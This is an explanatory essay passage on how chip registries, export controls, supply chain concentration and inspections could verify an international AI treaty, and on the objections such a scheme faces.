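The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its members from exporting nuclear material to states that don't accept IAEA safeguards. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement on the same model. Members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met safety and security standards set by a new International AI Agency.

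He would build it in four phases: a registry of chips with unique identities, a documented chain of custody with random audits, security features on the chips, and a refusal to supply countries outside the scheme. He thinks the registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

This plan is much easier to start than the draft treaty, because it extends existing export controls and needs only the few governments that supply the chips. Unlike those controls, it also offers China a way to regain access by accepting safeguards. But Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin with American allies and without China. It would then give allies assurance about their customers but little information about China, and it would give China no assurance about the United States.

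Belfield argues that withholding new chips would be effective because old ones soon become uncompetitive. That is true for a company trying to keep up with the leaders, but not for someone who needs only a fixed amount of computing for one dangerous model. He also expects resentment from countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, since the scheme, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would divide the world into those who may have the technology and those who may not.

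### How governments could lose the option

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so later. He describes 15 developments that could stop them and rates how reversible each one is. Governments could recover if someone found a way to fool chip monitoring, but recovery would be difficult if chipmaking spread too widely. Creating a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse, because a developer can't prove to another country that it has deleted every copy.

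He doesn't think anyone can say in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, so he recommends acting early. One of his main recommendations is to keep the supply chain concentrated. Governments would allow chipmaking machines only into countries likely to accept inspections later, which would leave fewer factories to watch. They would also encourage small buyers to rent computing power rather than buy chips, so that most chips stayed in a few large data centres.

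These measures are a small burden compared with a halt, but they are awkward to combine with the treaty they are meant to make possible, because China would have to be a founding member and is also the main country from which the United States withholds machines. Keeping the supply chain concentrated gives countries more time to negotiate a treaty but doesn't bring one closer, so Barnett also recommends talks with China, starting with exchanges of information such as the locations of large data centres.

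There may be little time to use the supply chain to verify a treaty. Ansari finds that the hardware a treaty would need most is also the least mature, and that developing it could take about as long as the present concentration of chipmaking lasts.

### Objections and how well they can be met

China's separate supply chain is less of a problem for a treaty than for an export ban, because China could join a treaty. If it did, SMIC's fabs and CXMT's memory plants would be extra sites to inspect, and a fab is much harder to hide than a shipment of smuggled chips. If it stayed out, inspectors could not monitor its output, which would grow each year.

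Governments could account for some of the chips already dispersed by buying them back, requiring sellers to hand over their records, and protecting and offering asylum to people who report hidden stocks. Scher and colleagues expect these methods to work on companies and individuals. But a government that wanted to hide chips could block most of these methods on its own territory, so other countries would have to rely on foreign intelligence and whistleblowers.

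States may also refuse to let foreigners into military sites. The draft responds to this by allowing more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive data centres. There is also a precedent for intrusive checks, which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted on their nuclear forces in the START treaties despite deep distrust. Barnett suggests that satellite images, power supplies and sales records could replace some visits. Those methods might show that a base had received no new chips, but not what the chips already inside were doing, so this objection too has only a partial answer.

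Supply chain controls can do almost nothing about a dangerous model once it exists. Barnett thinks it very likely that such a model could run on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. The draft's lighter rules for running models rest on a judgement from August 2025 that existing AI didn't obviously seem able to speed up dangerous research by itself. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and if the judgement no longer holds, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use finished models. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than checking for training.

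Counting chips also can't answer the objection that research could make a fixed limit too loose. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one H100 within three years to give the same protection. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work.

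Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a few researchers with ordinary computers may be enough to come up with a better algorithm. The drafters call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend these as necessary. Their argument is consistent, but it means a lasting treaty would depend on watching people, and the chip supply chain gives governments no special advantage in doing that.
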